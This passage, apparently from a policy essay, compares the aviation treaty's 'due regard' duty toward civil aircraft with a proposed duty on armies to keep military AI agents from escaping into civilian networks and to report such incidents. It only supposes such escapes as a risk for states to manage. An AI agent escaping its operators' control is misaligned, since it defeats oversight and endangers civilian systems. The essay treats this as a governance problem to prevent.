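The panel's brief also cited aviation as a field that learned to manage risk by reporting incidents. Aviation has separated civilian from military use since 1944. The Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international air travel, applies only to civil aircraft and expressly excludes those of armies, customs services and police forces. But it also requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civilian aircraft when they write rules for their military aircraft. The drafters accepted that no country would let foreigners regulate its military aircraft, but they also knew that military and civilian aircraft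 share the same airspace.

Military and civilian AI agents use the same internet. A duty similar to the aviation rule would require armies to take precautions against their agents escaping into civilian networks, and ideally to tell other governments quickly if any did. States could accept this duty without opening their weapons programmes to inspection, and it would give a scientific panel at least some military incidents to learn from. It would be hard to enforce, and armies have shot down airliners despite the aviation rule. But it would require far less of states than the treaty that failed in Geneva, and every state with computers has some interest in it.
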